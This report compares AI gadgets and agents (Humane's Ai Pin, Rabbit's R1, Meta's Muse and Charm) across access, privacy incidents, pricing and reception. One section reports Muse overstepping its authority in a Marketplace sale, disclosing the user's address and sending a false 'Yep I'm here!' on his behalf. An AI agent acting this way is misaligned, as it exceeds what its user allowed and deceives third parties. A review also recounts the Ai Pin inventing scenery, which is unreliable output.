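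*Agents Unleashed*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the agent works. A central program called a gateway connects the agent to chat apps, browser sessions and cloud services. The agent keeps its memory in text files that both it and the user can edit. One file holds facts about the user, another holds rules for the agent's behaviour, and a file named HEARTBEAT sets when and how the agent connects with different applications. The user chooses the language model, which can come from Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI or others.

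Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to NDTV. In May, four months before Muse launched, Mann (2026) reported in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* that the company was training an agent inspired by OpenClaw for ordinary consumers. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* repeated one of that report's reasons, that OpenClaw was far too complicated for most people without technical skills, and noted that the name might change before release. Hatch was very probably an early name for Muse.

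Users talk to both agents in a chat, including through WhatsApp. Both remember the user between conversations, connect to many other services and work without a fresh instruction for every step. A developer can copy these ideas without copying code, and other agents had adopted some of them too. Polat (2026), a product designer, argues in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* that nothing in Muse was fundamentally new, and that anyone willing to tinker could have done the same things six months earlier with OpenClaw or similar tools. Polat credits Muse's popularity to its design, its marketing and Meta's ability to pay for it with advertising income.

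The main difference is where the agent runs. A user who installs OpenClaw on a personal computer may give it access to everything on that computer, and has to set up any restrictions themselves. Muse runs on a virtual machine that Meta maintains, with Sentinel already in place. This removes most of the technical work and keeps the agent away from the files on the user's computer, but the user cannot choose the model and must trust Meta with the machine. Meta has promised a version called Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds.

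Because of OpenClaw, Meta started from a better position than the start-ups had. Rabbit announced its hardware while it was still trying to build an agent that could use websites, and Humane shipped its pin with few services to connect to. By the time Meta's designers began work on the Charm in 2026, thousands of people were already running agents like OpenClaw, and Meta knew roughly what these agents could do.

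### When the network or the agent fails

If any of these devices loses its connection before the owner finishes speaking, the dinner order stops. After that, the effect depends on the agent. At launch, the R1 needed its owner to pick from the results and confirm, so a lost connection usually meant starting again. Muse can keep working on its virtual machine while the Charm has no signal, such as in a tunnel, and will stop only when it needs an answer from the owner.

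An agent can also fail while the network still works. An Ai Pin wearer could still make a phone call, since that did not require a language model to write an answer, although wearers usually started calls by voice command. An R1 owner whose web agent failed could still ask a question or play music. The Charm has fewer fallbacks because nearly everything Meta advertises it for, from meeting notes to price alerts, goes through Muse, and it cannot make ordinary phone calls.

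The Ai Pin had the most complete failure. When Humane shut down its servers on 28 February 2025, voice requests, AI answers and the web portal all stopped working. Humane told owners that some offline features would remain, such as checking the battery level. Owners could not move to another device because the assistant existed only on the Ai Pin. Humane had shown its operating system running in a car and on a television a few months before the shutdown, but it never sold such a product.

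R1 owners are somewhat better protected, since they can use Rabbit's intern in a browser, but that still depends on Rabbit's servers. Muse depends just as heavily on Meta's servers, but the Charm is only one way to reach it. Muse has the same memory and connected apps on a phone or the web, and it can also take approvals from a watch. If the Charm's battery dies before the owner approves a dinner order, they can finish the order in Muse on a phone.

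## What access does each device need, and what has gone wrong?

People give an AI gadget three kinds of access. Sensor access covers microphones and cameras. Account access covers email, calendars, shops and other services the assistant can look into. Authority to act is permission to spend money, send messages or post in the owner's name. For example, Muse can finish a dinner order on a phone after the Charm's battery dies because the owner has already given it a delivery account and a way to pay.

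An owner can separately allow a device to listen through a microphone, read email or make purchases, and each puts different people at risk. A microphone picks up colleagues and strangers who haven't agreed to be heard. An email account contains years of messages from other people as well as the owner. A bad purchase mostly hurts the person who pays for it.

| | Ai Pin | R1 | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
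| Microphone | While the wearer touched the pin | While the owner holds the talk button | After a button press, and throughout a meeting when taking notes |
| Cameras | When the wearer asked | When the owner asks; the lens otherwise faces inward | When the owner asks or taps the screen |
| Accounts | Contacts and Tidal | Four services at launch; later, other websites the owner logs in to | Connected apps such as email and calendar, and websites in Muse's browser |
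| Spending | None | Food and rides at launch, after confirmation | Purchases, after approval |
| Sending and posting | Calls and texts | No texts or posts at launch | Emails, messages and phone calls to businesses, through Muse |

The Ai Pin requested the least access, mainly because it could do the least, while the Charm requests the most. TechSpot notes that the Charm's usefulness depends on how much access its owner grants. Without any connected accounts, the $299 device answers questions and takes notes. Owners also can't give it access to every service. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

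Accounts and permissions are tied to Muse, so a person who already uses Muse on a phone does not have to grant the Charm new access. The Charm adds another set of microphones and cameras, and it is another small device that can be lost.

### When the microphones and cameras are on

The Ai Pin sat on the wearer's chest with its camera facing outward. To reassure people in front of it, Humane fitted a "Trust Light" that came on whenever the camera, microphone or other sensors were active. Humane said a separate chip controlled the light, and that the pin would stop working if someone tampered with it. The light was a sensible precaution, but it helped only people who noticed it and knew what it meant, and it didn't affect what happened to a recording afterwards.

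The Charm relies more on its owner to activate it. Meta says the cameras work only on request, and Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) adds that they do not record everything around the owner all day. The owner must also press a button and use a fingerprint to talk to Muse, whereas the Friend pendant listens all the time.

A button also avoids the need for a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta", which a device can mishear and must keep its microphone on to detect. By October 2026 Meta had admitted that its smart glasses recorded conversations without the wake phrase, TechSpot reported. The Charm should be less prone to accidental recording because it needs a fingerprint, which an accidental press inside a bag would not provide. Nobody has yet had time to test this over months of use.

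For meeting notes, a single press keeps the microphones on for an hour or more, and most of the voices they record are not the owner's. Meta shows the notes appearing live on the Charm's screen, which would alert the others if the device lay face up on the table but not if it hung from a bag. About a dozen US states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. An approval step does not meet this requirement, because only the owner is asked.

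### How long Meta keeps the audio

Meta has not said how long it keeps the audio of a meeting, according to TechSpot. A company can delete the audio as soon as it has turned the speech into text, or keep it for months to improve its software. Buyers would also want to know whether Meta's staff or contractors can listen.

Meta's rules for its smart glasses may not apply to the Charm, but they show what the company has considered acceptable. In April 2025 Meta began storing voice recordings from the glasses by default and removed the setting that prevented this, so owners had to delete recordings themselves (MacRumors, *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI*, 2025). The Decoder reported that Meta could keep recordings and transcripts for up to a year and that trained reviewers could use them to improve its speech technology. Meta deleted accidental recordings within 90 days.

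When a wearer asked the glasses about something in view, Meta also stored the photo, and contractors sometimes reviewed and labelled these images, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* Meta told Engadget that it filtered the data to protect people's privacy.

If Meta used the same limits for the Charm, it could keep a meeting recorded this month until December 2027. This would be more serious than with the glasses, because a meeting may include salaries, a client's plans or someone's illness, while a typical glasses recording is a short command such as a request for the next song. Until Meta publishes a retention period for meeting audio, the cautious assumption is that it keeps the recording.

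When Humane announced the Ai Pin's shutdown, it gave owners ten days to download their photos and notes, and said it would then delete any remaining data.

### The service keys in Rabbit's code

The R1's best-known security failure involved service keys that Rabbit had left in its code. Rabbitude, a group of developers who had been reverse-engineering the R1's software, disclosed the problem in June 2024. The keys worked like passwords, identifying Rabbit's software to the outside services that produced the R1's voice, looked up places and sent email.

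Rabbitude said it had obtained the code in May and found the keys written directly into it. The most serious one was for the service that turned Rabbit's text into speech, which kept a history of what it had read aloud. The group said anyone with that key could read every answer any R1 had spoken, change answers, or stop the devices from working. It did not publish the answers. Another key gave access to emails sent through Rabbit's system.

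A device's answers can be as private as its owner's questions. If an owner photographs a hospital letter and asks for a summary, the summary contains the diagnosis.

Rabbit first said it had learned of an alleged breach and knew of no leaked customer data or compromise of its systems. It then replaced the keys, and later said that an employee, since dismissed, had leaked them. The leak may explain how the group got in, but not why Rabbit had put keys with such wide powers in its code, where any employee who could read the code could copy them. The usual practice is to store keys separately and limit what each one can do. Rabbit said it moved more of its keys into a separate store after the disclosure.

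An approval step would not have helped, because the weakness was between Rabbit and its suppliers. An R1 owner who refused every purchase could still have had their answers in the exposed history. A Charm owner similarly depends on Meta's servers, but so does anyone who uses Muse on a phone, so the Charm barely changes this risk. Meta has far more security staff than Rabbit had, but it also holds far more data about each user, so a comparable mistake would expose more.

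Rabbit disclosed a smaller problem in July 2024, this time in the device itself. The R1 kept logs that owners couldn't erase, and someone with a lost, stolen or resold unit might have been able to read them after breaking its protections. Rabbit reduced the logging and added a factory reset.

The Charm adds a risk here because it is one more device that an owner can lose. The fingerprint sensor should stop someone who happens to find it from giving Muse orders. A determined thief might instead try to extract any data stored on the Charm, so it matters how much it stores and how quickly the owner can revoke its access to Muse.

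### A buyer with the seller's address

The first widely reported privacy complaints about Muse came within weeks of its launch, well before anyone could buy a Charm. In September Matt Robb, a YouTuber, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He says Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, gave his home address to the buyer and did not tell him until late that night.

Constantin reconstructs the evening from a screenshot Robb posted of Muse's explanation. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account and offered another day.

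David Singleton of Meta's Muse team contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton said that when Meta investigated similar reports, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputes this in his case, and says Muse did not ask about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

Singleton's statement concerned earlier complaints, so it is weak evidence about this one. Robb's account is only one side, though the screenshot supports much of it. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Robb had told Muse to deal with the listings, and Muse may have treated that as permission to do whatever a sale normally involves, including telling the buyer where to come. Muse keeps a record of its actions, so Meta should be able to check when Muse asked for permission and what Robb had allowed.

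An approval step would have prevented this if it had come before the message was sent and had shown the address. The false reply at 9:27 is harder to prevent because few people would want to approve every line of a chat about a keyboard. Muse therefore has to avoid making claims about its user that it has no evidence for.

The Charm inherits this risk from Muse and could reduce or increase it. Owners may get requests for approval sooner because the device hangs from their keys. But the Charm also encourages short spoken instructions, and one like "deal with my listings today" leaves nearly every decision to Muse.

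### Contractors on the phone

Muse can telephone American businesses to book a haircut, check stock or ask for a quote, but it passed some of those requests to human contractors, who placed the calls. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Meta had enabled this service for half of its employees in mid-September. The report drew on internal posts and describes a test on staff, not on the public. Employees could opt out by joining a group.

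Meta had a practical reason to use human callers. Some businesses hang up on a machine, as one employee found when Muse tried to reach an insurance company. A vice president in Meta's AI group wrote that human callers could succeed 95 to 98 percent of the time in some tests, and that AI calling had a lower, unspecified rate.

Employees worried about what the contractors would learn. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," one wrote. Another had asked Muse to negotiate a bill with an internet provider, and said the transcript showed the contractor making a racist reference. The vice president apologized, said that contractor would not work on Meta projects again, and admitted that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss". Meta had rolled back the feature for the time being.

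Publicly, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to help Meta add protections before any release. He said Meta would offer the feature only when it was ready and with proper disclosures. He did not say what the disclosures would be or who would receive them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*).

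Stanciuc also makes a more important objection, noting that Meta's assurances about virtual machines concern where the software runs and do not cover human callers. Isolating one user's machine from another's is useful, but a caller negotiating a bill needs the customer's name, probably an account number, and perhaps the answer to a security question. The virtual machine no longer protects those details once a contractor has them.

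Asking employees only to approve the call would have changed little, because they wanted Muse to make it. They needed to know that a person would place the call and which details that person would see. If the screen had shown this, they could have refused or made the call themselves, though no prompt could have prevented the contractor's remark.

The Charm isn't involved in placing these calls, but its owner can still ask Muse to make one, so the same risk would apply if Meta brought back human callers.

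### Private documents behind shared links

In October Meta suspended a feature that let people share their Muse conversations by link. The security firm Claroc had found that outsiders could discover the links, some of which led to sensitive documents. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) attributes the fault to where Meta had put one part of the web address.

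Many sharing tools protect a page with a long random code in its address. Anyone with the full address can open the page, but nobody can guess it. Meta made Muse's codes long enough but put them in the hostname, the part of an address that a browser looks up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of sites. Some companies record these lookups and let customers search them, so the records contained the secret code and a title describing the conversation.

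Claroc found more than 6,800 such addresses and opened a few hundred of the pages, generally without needing an account. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review marked for its chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income. The figure of 6,800 is a count of links, not of private documents. Claroc did not ask the people involved what they had meant to share. It found no evidence of misuse but could not rule out that someone else had discovered the links first.

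Meta said that it had designed these pages so that people with a link could open them, but that it had paused sharing while it reviewed the report and considered changing how outsiders could discover the links. The pause seems to have worked. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that forty previously accessible pages no longer opened when tested again, although their addresses, including their descriptive titles, remained in the DNS records.

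Meta had already had trouble with shared chats in June 2025, when users of its Meta AI app were publishing conversations to a public feed, often without realizing it. A researcher also found a bug that exposed conversations nobody had shared, and received a $10,000 reward for reporting it, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). The public feed problem and the later episode had different causes, but in both, people sharing a chat could easily have misjudged who could read it.

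An approval step would probably not have prevented the Muse exposure. Users had presumably chosen to create the links, and they would have approved them because neither they nor, apparently, Meta knew that the addresses were searchable. Requiring recipients to log in would have worked better.

The fault was in Muse, so it would have affected chats started on a phone as much as those started on a Charm. But the Charm may give people more sensitive material to share. One of the exposed pages contained preparation notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab, including a contact's name and the meeting time. If a Charm had been on the table, Muse could have produced notes of the call itself.

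## What did each device cost, how was it sold, and was supply limited?

The Charm costs $299, which covers the hardware and a year of mobile data, since most people can use Muse free. Humane charged $699 for the Ai Pin, and Rabbit charged $199 for the R1. These purchase prices are a poor guide to the total cost of owning the devices because each company handled mobile service differently.

| | Ai Pin | R1 | Charm |
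|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $699; $799 in some finishes | $199 | $299 |
| Later price | $499 from October 2024 | – | – |
| Mobile service | $24 a month, compulsory | Owner's own SIM card and plan | 12 months of Verizon 5G, then a paid plan with no published price |
| AI service | Part of the $24 | No subscription | Free tier of Muse |
| First sales channel | Humane's website | Rabbit's website | The Muse app, then Meta's stores |
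| Stock figures from the maker | None | Batches of 10,000, then one of 50,000 | None |

### What Humane and Rabbit charged for

Humane's $699 price included the pin, two battery boosters, a charging pad and a charging case. The $24 monthly subscription covered a phone number, unlimited calls, texts and data on T-Mobile's network, online storage and the AI service. Without the subscription, the pin did almost nothing, even on Wi-Fi. Most owners were also still paying for a phone.

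In October 2024, six months after the first deliveries, Humane cut the price of the pin to $499 but kept the monthly charge, which some people objected to as a second phone bill.

Rabbit sold the R1 for $199 with no subscription. An Ai Pin owner paid about that much in subscription fees over eight months. R1 owners who stayed on Wi-Fi or shared a phone's connection didn't need to buy a data plan. For use elsewhere, a small prepaid plan in the United States costs roughly $10 a month.

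### The Charm's free year

The free year of 5G starts when the owner first activates it, which they can do until 31 December 2027, according to Hale (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299*. Someone who gets a Charm this Christmas and doesn't use it for months therefore loses none of the free year. An owner who activates the service on the last day would have it free until the end of 2028.

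Meta ties the plan to one device and one Meta account, so someone who sells their Charm after four months probably can't transfer the remaining eight months to the buyer. This should lower the resale price.

Meta may slow the connection after a monthly data threshold, but this is unlikely to matter much to most owners because speech uses little data. At 32 kilobits per second, a reasonable rate for compressed speech, a two-hour meeting uses about 29 megabytes, and twenty such meetings use less than 600. Photos would add more. Meta has not published the threshold, so a buyer who plans to record meetings all day over 5G cannot check whether the plan includes enough full-speed data.

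After the free year, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service", according to Meta's legal disclosures as quoted in Skimwire's *Meta Muse Charm* (2026). TechSpot notes that Meta has not listed a price for that plan. Buyers therefore have to decide now without knowing what they will pay for service after the first year. The first owners will need the plan in December 2027, so Meta has a year to choose a price and can first look at how people use the Charm.

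Skimwire notes that Meta has not explained what will still work over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth without a paid plan. Meta's wording suggests that only the mobile connection stops. Cutting off the rest would be odd, because the owner could still use Muse free on a phone.

In November, a month before the launch, The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* cited one unnamed source as saying that Meta planned to charge $300 and offer subsidies to users. The launch price was within a dollar of that figure. The free year of 5G may be all or part of the subsidy the source meant. If Meta would otherwise charge $10 a month, the free year is worth $120, or 40 percent of the device's price.

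### The cost over two years

Over two years, the Charm will almost certainly cost much less than the Ai Pin did. An Ai Pin bought at launch would have cost $1,275 before tax, counting $699 for the device and $24 a month for service. The Charm costs $299 plus mobile service in the second year, whose monthly price is unknown. To match the Ai Pin's total, Meta would have to charge about $81 a month, which is more than many Americans pay for a phone with unlimited data. Even to match the $1,075 total for an Ai Pin bought at the reduced price, it would have to charge about $65 a month.

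The R1 is a closer rival, at $199 + (24 × $10) = $439 over two years with a $10-a-month data plan. The Charm costs less than that if Meta charges under about $11.70 a month in the second year. American carriers usually charge around $10 to $15 a month to connect a watch, which is probably the best guide to what a data plan for another small device will cost. At those prices, the Charm would cost between $419 and $479 over two years.

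| Option | Device | Service over two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai Pin at the launch price | $699 | $576 | $1,275 |
| Ai Pin at the reduced price | $499 | $576 | $1,075 |
| R1 with a $10 monthly data plan | $199 | $240 | $439 |
| R1 on Wi-Fi or a phone's connection | $199 | $0 | $199 |
| Charm, if the second year costs $24 a month | $299 | $288 | $587 |
| Charm, if the second year costs $10 a month | $299 | $120 | $419 |
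| Charm, with no mobile plan in the second year | $299 | $0 | $299 |
| Muse on a phone the user already owns | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The most important comparison for the Charm is with the Muse app, because the app costs a phone owner nothing extra. A Charm buyer therefore pays $299 for a faster way to reach Muse and for access when they have no phone to hand. At ten uses a day for two years, the Charm costs about four cents per use, if the owner drops the mobile plan after the first year. An owner who tires of it after a month and doesn't return it in time will have spent the full $299 on one month of use.

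Humane did not keep the Ai Pin running for two years. A buyer who received one on 11 April 2024 could use it for less than eleven months before Humane shut down the servers. At the standard rates, that buyer paid $699 plus eleven monthly charges, for a total of $963, or about $88 for each month of use. A two-year cost estimate holds only if the maker keeps the service running that long. Meta is in no danger of running out of money as Humane did, but a large company can also drop a product that sells badly.

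### Who pays for the AI

A phone maker has few further costs after selling a phone, but the maker of a dedicated AI gadget pays for computing each time the owner asks a question. Customers who use the gadget more therefore cost the company more.

If each request cost Rabbit one cent and an owner made 20 a day, that owner would cost the company $73 a year. That is more than a third of the R1's $199 price, which also had to cover building and shipping the device. Humane's subscription was unpopular, but it gave the company income for as long as an owner kept using the pin. Without a subscription, Rabbit needed cheaper models, new buyers or more money from investors.

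Meta can pay for Muse with its advertising income, and most of the cost doesn't come from the Charm, since far more people use Muse on phones. Meta also benefits from people's queries to its models, which Axios reported at Muse's launch that it can use by default, although users can turn this off. If the Charm encourages its owner to talk to Muse more often, Meta would get more queries and more chances to become the place where the owner shops.

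This may explain why Meta can afford to sell the Charm for a modest $299 with a year of 5G included. Meta has not published what the device costs to make, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is profitable at that price.

### How Humane and Rabbit took orders

Humane opened US orders on its website on 16 November 2023, about five months before it could deliver. Mickle and Griffith reported in the New York Times that the company hoped to sell 100,000 pins in 2024 and had received about 10,000 orders by early April. No reviews had been published by then. Supply did not limit orders, because anyone who wanted a pin could order one, but few people did at $699 plus a subscription.

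Rabbit opened pre-orders for the R1 on 9 January 2024 and sold out the first batch of 10,000 within 24 hours. The company said it would have been happy to sell 500 on launch day. It immediately opened a second batch with a later delivery date, and within about ten days it had sold five batches, or 50,000 devices. It then opened a sixth batch of 50,000 for delivery in the summer.

"Sold out" was a slightly misleading description. Rabbit had not yet made these devices, so each batch was a group of preorders with its own delivery slot, and buyers who missed one batch could order from the next. Rabbit could announce a new sell-out each time a batch filled, and later buyers could see that thousands of people had ordered before them.

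Still, the demand was real. Rabbit disclosed the size of its batches and that they had sold out, so outsiders could calculate its total orders. It took 50,000 orders at $199 in ten days, worth about $10 million, while Humane took 10,000 orders at $699 in nearly five months, worth about $7 million.

Price was one reason people ordered the R1. Another was an offer from Perplexity, whose search service the device used. In January, Perplexity promised the first 100,000 R1 buyers a free year of its Pro plan, which normally cost $200, a dollar more than the R1. Anyone already planning to pay for the plan could in effect get the R1 for free, so some of the later orders are weak evidence of demand for the hardware.

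Both companies also took their first orders before anyone could read an independent review of a finished device, so customers had only demonstrations and announcements to go on. Those orders measured how appealing the idea was at a given price, but they could not be used to predict how well the products would retain buyers.

### Asking Muse for a Charm

At the Charm's unveiling in September, Zuckerberg said only that Meta planned to have it ready to ship in time for the holidays (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*). The R1's first buyers had to wait months for a device that Rabbit had yet to manufacture, but people who order a Charm now don't.

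For the first two days, until the Charm reached stores, buyers could order one only by asking Muse in its mobile app. On 1 December, Meta's website did not sell the device, according to Skimwire, and the product page had a "Notify me" button instead of a buy button. Shipping and returns are free.

Selling the Charm this way demonstrates how Meta wants people to use it, because buyers have already given Muse a payment method and let it buy something before the device arrives. Meta also spends very little on advertising, because these customers are already in the app.

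According to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), customers can buy the Charm through Muse or at Meta Lab stores, the company's own shops. Selling through Muse keeps out impulse buyers, however, and Meta's terms require anyone who wants a Charm to sign up for Muse. An ordinary web shop would be easier for people who have never used the agent, or who want to buy the device as a gift without giving Muse a credit card, though they can go to a store instead.

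Meta has few shops, although it is adding more. It lists the Charm among the products at its Los Angeles store. Earlier this year it announced more than 50 smaller Meta Lab spaces inside Best Buy stores in the United States and Canada. Each is roughly 900 square feet and has Meta's own sales staff. Meta planned these spaces for glasses and headsets, and has not said clearly whether they will also carry the Charm. If they do, many more Americans will be able to handle one before buying it.

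Sales of the Charm are limited to adults in the United States. KBY Technologies reports that Meta gave no release date for Britain, and advises British readers to wait. An imported Charm would have no mobile service there.

### Is the Charm in short supply?

There is no good evidence that Meta launched the Charm in limited quantities. Nobody at the company appears to have said so publicly, and Meta has published no production figure, batch size or sales target. TechSpot, Skimwire and Sunil all explain how to buy the device, and none mentions a cap on orders, a waiting list or a sell-out.

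The "Notify me" button on the Charm's web page, which asks visitors to leave their details, is better explained by Meta's choice of sales channel than by a shortage. The page had the button on the day orders opened, when people could order only through Muse. The button could still suggest a shortage, because online shops often use one for products that have run out, and Meta sells the Charm in only one country, through one app and a small number of shops.

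The number of places selling the Charm is not a reliable guide to how many Meta has made. Meta could have a million in storage and still want the first customers to order through Muse, or it could fill the shelves of 50 shops on opening day with only 5,000 devices, 100 for each shop.

Meta has been open about shortages of other products. In January 2026 it paused plans to sell its Ray-Ban Display glasses in Britain, France, Italy and Canada. VICE quotes the company as blaming "unprecedented demand and limited inventory", with waiting lists that stretched well into the year. Meta also described a special Xbox edition of its Quest 3S headset as "extremely limited" at launch. It has not said anything similar about the Charm, which weakly suggests that it has enough of them. But the device has been on sale for only a few days, and stock could still run short before Christmas.

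### What a shortage would mean

If the Charm sells out, it will be hard to know what that means without unit figures. The Xbox headset sold out at Meta's own shop in less than a week, while Best Buy still had it in stock. Road to VR's *Quest 3S Xbox Edition Sells Out in Just Days From Meta* left it unclear whether demand had been higher than expected or Meta had kept little stock to sell directly.

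A company can run short because it can't get enough parts or factory time, or because it made a small first batch to gauge demand. It may also be holding devices back, because a sell-out brings press coverage and makes hesitant customers hurry. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart at first, and more than one can apply.

| Reason for a shortage | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Scarce production | Delivery dates slip in every channel at once, and Meta or a supplier names the part or factory responsible |
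| A test of demand | Meta orders a much larger second run, or opens new countries, soon after the first run sells |
| Publicity | Meta announces sell-outs without giving numbers, and keeps releasing small amounts of stock it already had |

Resale prices would help show how strong demand for the Charm is. If people pay well over $299 for a used one, demand exceeds supply at Meta's price, whatever the reason for the shortage. If used ones sell for $150 while Meta is sold out, the first run was probably small and the enthusiasm brief.

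A cautious first run would make sense for Meta. If Humane had built 100,000 pins to match its target, about 90,000 would have been unsold in early April 2024, when it had about 10,000 orders. Unsold gadgets lose value quickly, while a company that makes too few can usually make more. A shortage would also hurt Meta less than it would a start-up, because people who can't get a Charm can still use Muse on a phone.

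Rabbit's batches fit the second explanation best, with some of the third. The company clearly had not known how many people would buy the R1, and it made the sixth batch five times as large once it did. Within two weeks of launch, it could promise another 50,000 devices, which suggests that production was not a severe limit. It also posted quickly about each sell-out.

### How many people Meta can sell to

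Meta can advertise the Charm to everyone who opens Muse, whereas Humane and Rabbit had to find customers from scratch. According to Sunil, Meta says the app has more than 10 million monthly active users, less than three months after its launch. In its own announcement, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Muse Charm launches in the US*, Meta was vaguer, saying that "millions of people" use Muse for jobs such as booking appointments and filling grocery carts.

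If one percent of those 10 million existing users bought a Charm, Meta would have 100,000 buyers, which is the number Humane hoped for in its first year and about the total Rabbit later reported for the R1. If only one in a thousand bought one, Meta would have 10,000 buyers, as many as Humane had by April 2024.

Selling 100,000 Charms at $299 each would bring in just under $30 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, or nearly $19 million an hour, so its other business would bring in as much in about an hour and a half. Those sales could therefore be a success for this kind of gadget and still be too small to matter to Meta, unless buyers also use Muse far more than before.

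Many of the 10 million users are not likely customers. Meta counts people who used the app within a month, and a single visit may be enough. Some users are under 18 and can't buy the device. Others live where Verizon's signal is poor, or already own Meta's glasses and can talk to Muse through those.

Figures for downloads are less clear. Sunil cites the research firm Sensor Tower for 2.8 million Muse downloads in the United States and Canada in the app's first 12 days, then gives 1.8 million for the same 12 days, compared with 1.3 million for ChatGPT. The two Muse figures must measure different things. Canada is unlikely to explain the gap, since Axios reported that Muse was at first available only in the United States. The smaller figure may cover just one app store. By either figure, Muse had more downloads in those 12 days than the R1 and the Ai Pin together had buyers, although downloading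 a free app is a much smaller commitment than spending $299.

The first orders went through Muse, so they all came from people who had already chosen to use it. Strong early sales would show that some of Muse's keenest users wanted another way to reach it, but would be much weaker evidence of demand among the wider public, most of whom have never opened the app.

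## How were the Ai Pin, the R1 and later pendants received, and what became of them?

The first independent reviews of the Ai Pin and the R1 appeared in April 2024, after thousands of people had ordered the devices, and most were negative. Humane shut the pin down ten months later. Rabbit is still in business but has stopped making the R1. Of three well-known pendants that followed, Meta bought the maker of one, Amazon bought the maker of another, and reports disagree about what happened to the third.

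### Reviews of the Ai Pin

Wired and The Verge each gave the Ai Pin 4 out of 10, and Engadget gave it 50 out of 100, according to Tom's Guide's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*. The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed", and Fortune (2025) was still quoting him when Humane closed.

Reviewers of the Ai Pin kept running into the same faults. The pin Wired tested overheated after three questions and had to cool down. The one The Verge tested could not set an alarm or read a calendar, and it almost always failed to add items to an existing list. After two weeks of using the hand gestures, The Washington Post's reviewer still had trouble picking the right menu option. Engadget's reviewer was excited to show the pin to friends at first, but within a few days had no reason to wear it.

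In Inverse's review, *Humane's Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*, Wong reported that the pin would not stream music or upload videos for three days, until a factory reset fixed it. Over the next week or so, the pin overheated at least a dozen times and could take a few minutes to recover each time. It took up to six seconds to answer a question about the weather, while Siri and Alexa answered almost at once.

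Wong also caught the assistant making things up. At 1:30 a.m., with the blinds down, the pin described trees outside the window. When asked how it could see them, it added a white house, a block of flats and a blue sky with thin clouds. It also stored that Wong disliked shopping at Walmart, then said it had no such information when asked. Chatbots on phones made similar mistakes in 2024, but a phone's owner could see the photo and the answer together on screen and check them against the window, while the pin's wearer mostly had to take a spoken answer on trust.

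Some of the pin's features worked well. Engadget's reviewer, who speaks English and Mandarin, was impressed by how quickly and accurately it translated between them. The Verge's reviewer liked standing outside a restaurant and asking the pin whether the place had good reviews. Wong found phone calls and dictated texts reliable, and compared the pin to early versions of the Apple Watch, which took three generations to become good. Humane released only one generation, and buyers paid $699 plus a subscription for it while they waited for improvements.

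### Returns and a recall

By August 2024 Humane had shipped around 10,000 pins, but customers still had only about 7,000 of them, according to internal sales data obtained by The Verge and summarized in MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024). Two months earlier, customers had about 8,000, Quartz reported. Between May and August, customers returned more pins than they bought.

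These numbers suggest that roughly 30 percent of buyers returned their pins, but MacRumors puts the value of returns at $1 million, and 3,000 pins at $699 would have been worth about $2.1 million. Quartz describes the 10,000 as pins and accessories together, which may explain part of the gap. The $1 million figure implies about 1,400 returned pins, or 14 percent. Either rate is bad for a product that most buyers had ordered out of enthusiasm.

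On 31 October 2024 Humane also recalled about 10,500 Ai Pin charging cases because the lithium battery could overheat and start a fire, according to Justia's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024). Humane knew of one case that had melted while charging, and of no injuries. Owners could choose a replacement or a refund of $129 if the case had come with the pin, or $149 if bought separately.

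Humane said the replacement charge cases would take three to six months, putting delivery between the end of January and the end of April 2025, but the company closed in February. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin*, now tells anyone who still has a case to destroy it and offers nothing in return.

### The sale to HP

In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane for $116 million. That was about half of the $230 million investors had put in, and a small fraction of the company's earlier $850 million valuation, reported in Gizmodo's *Humane Bricks Its AI Pin as It Gets Acquired by HP*. HP got the Cosmos operating system, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and some of the staff, but TechSpot reported that it did not want the pin.

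Chaudhri and Bongiorno joined HP to set up a division that would put AI into its computers and printers. Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead* quotes Tuan Tran, HP's head of AI initiatives, as saying there would be "a time and place for pure AI devices", but HP apparently had no plans to sell one soon.

When Humane switched off its servers on 28 February, the Ai Pin's calls, messages and assistant all stopped working.

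Few owners got their money back. Humane refunded only pins shipped within the previous 90 days, and owners had to claim by 27 February, according to a Verge report copied on the site techyes. That put the cutoff around the end of November 2024, so someone who had paid $699 in April got nothing for the device. Humane also promised to refund subscription fees paid for the period after the shutdown, and to pay people still waiting for a replacement charging case.

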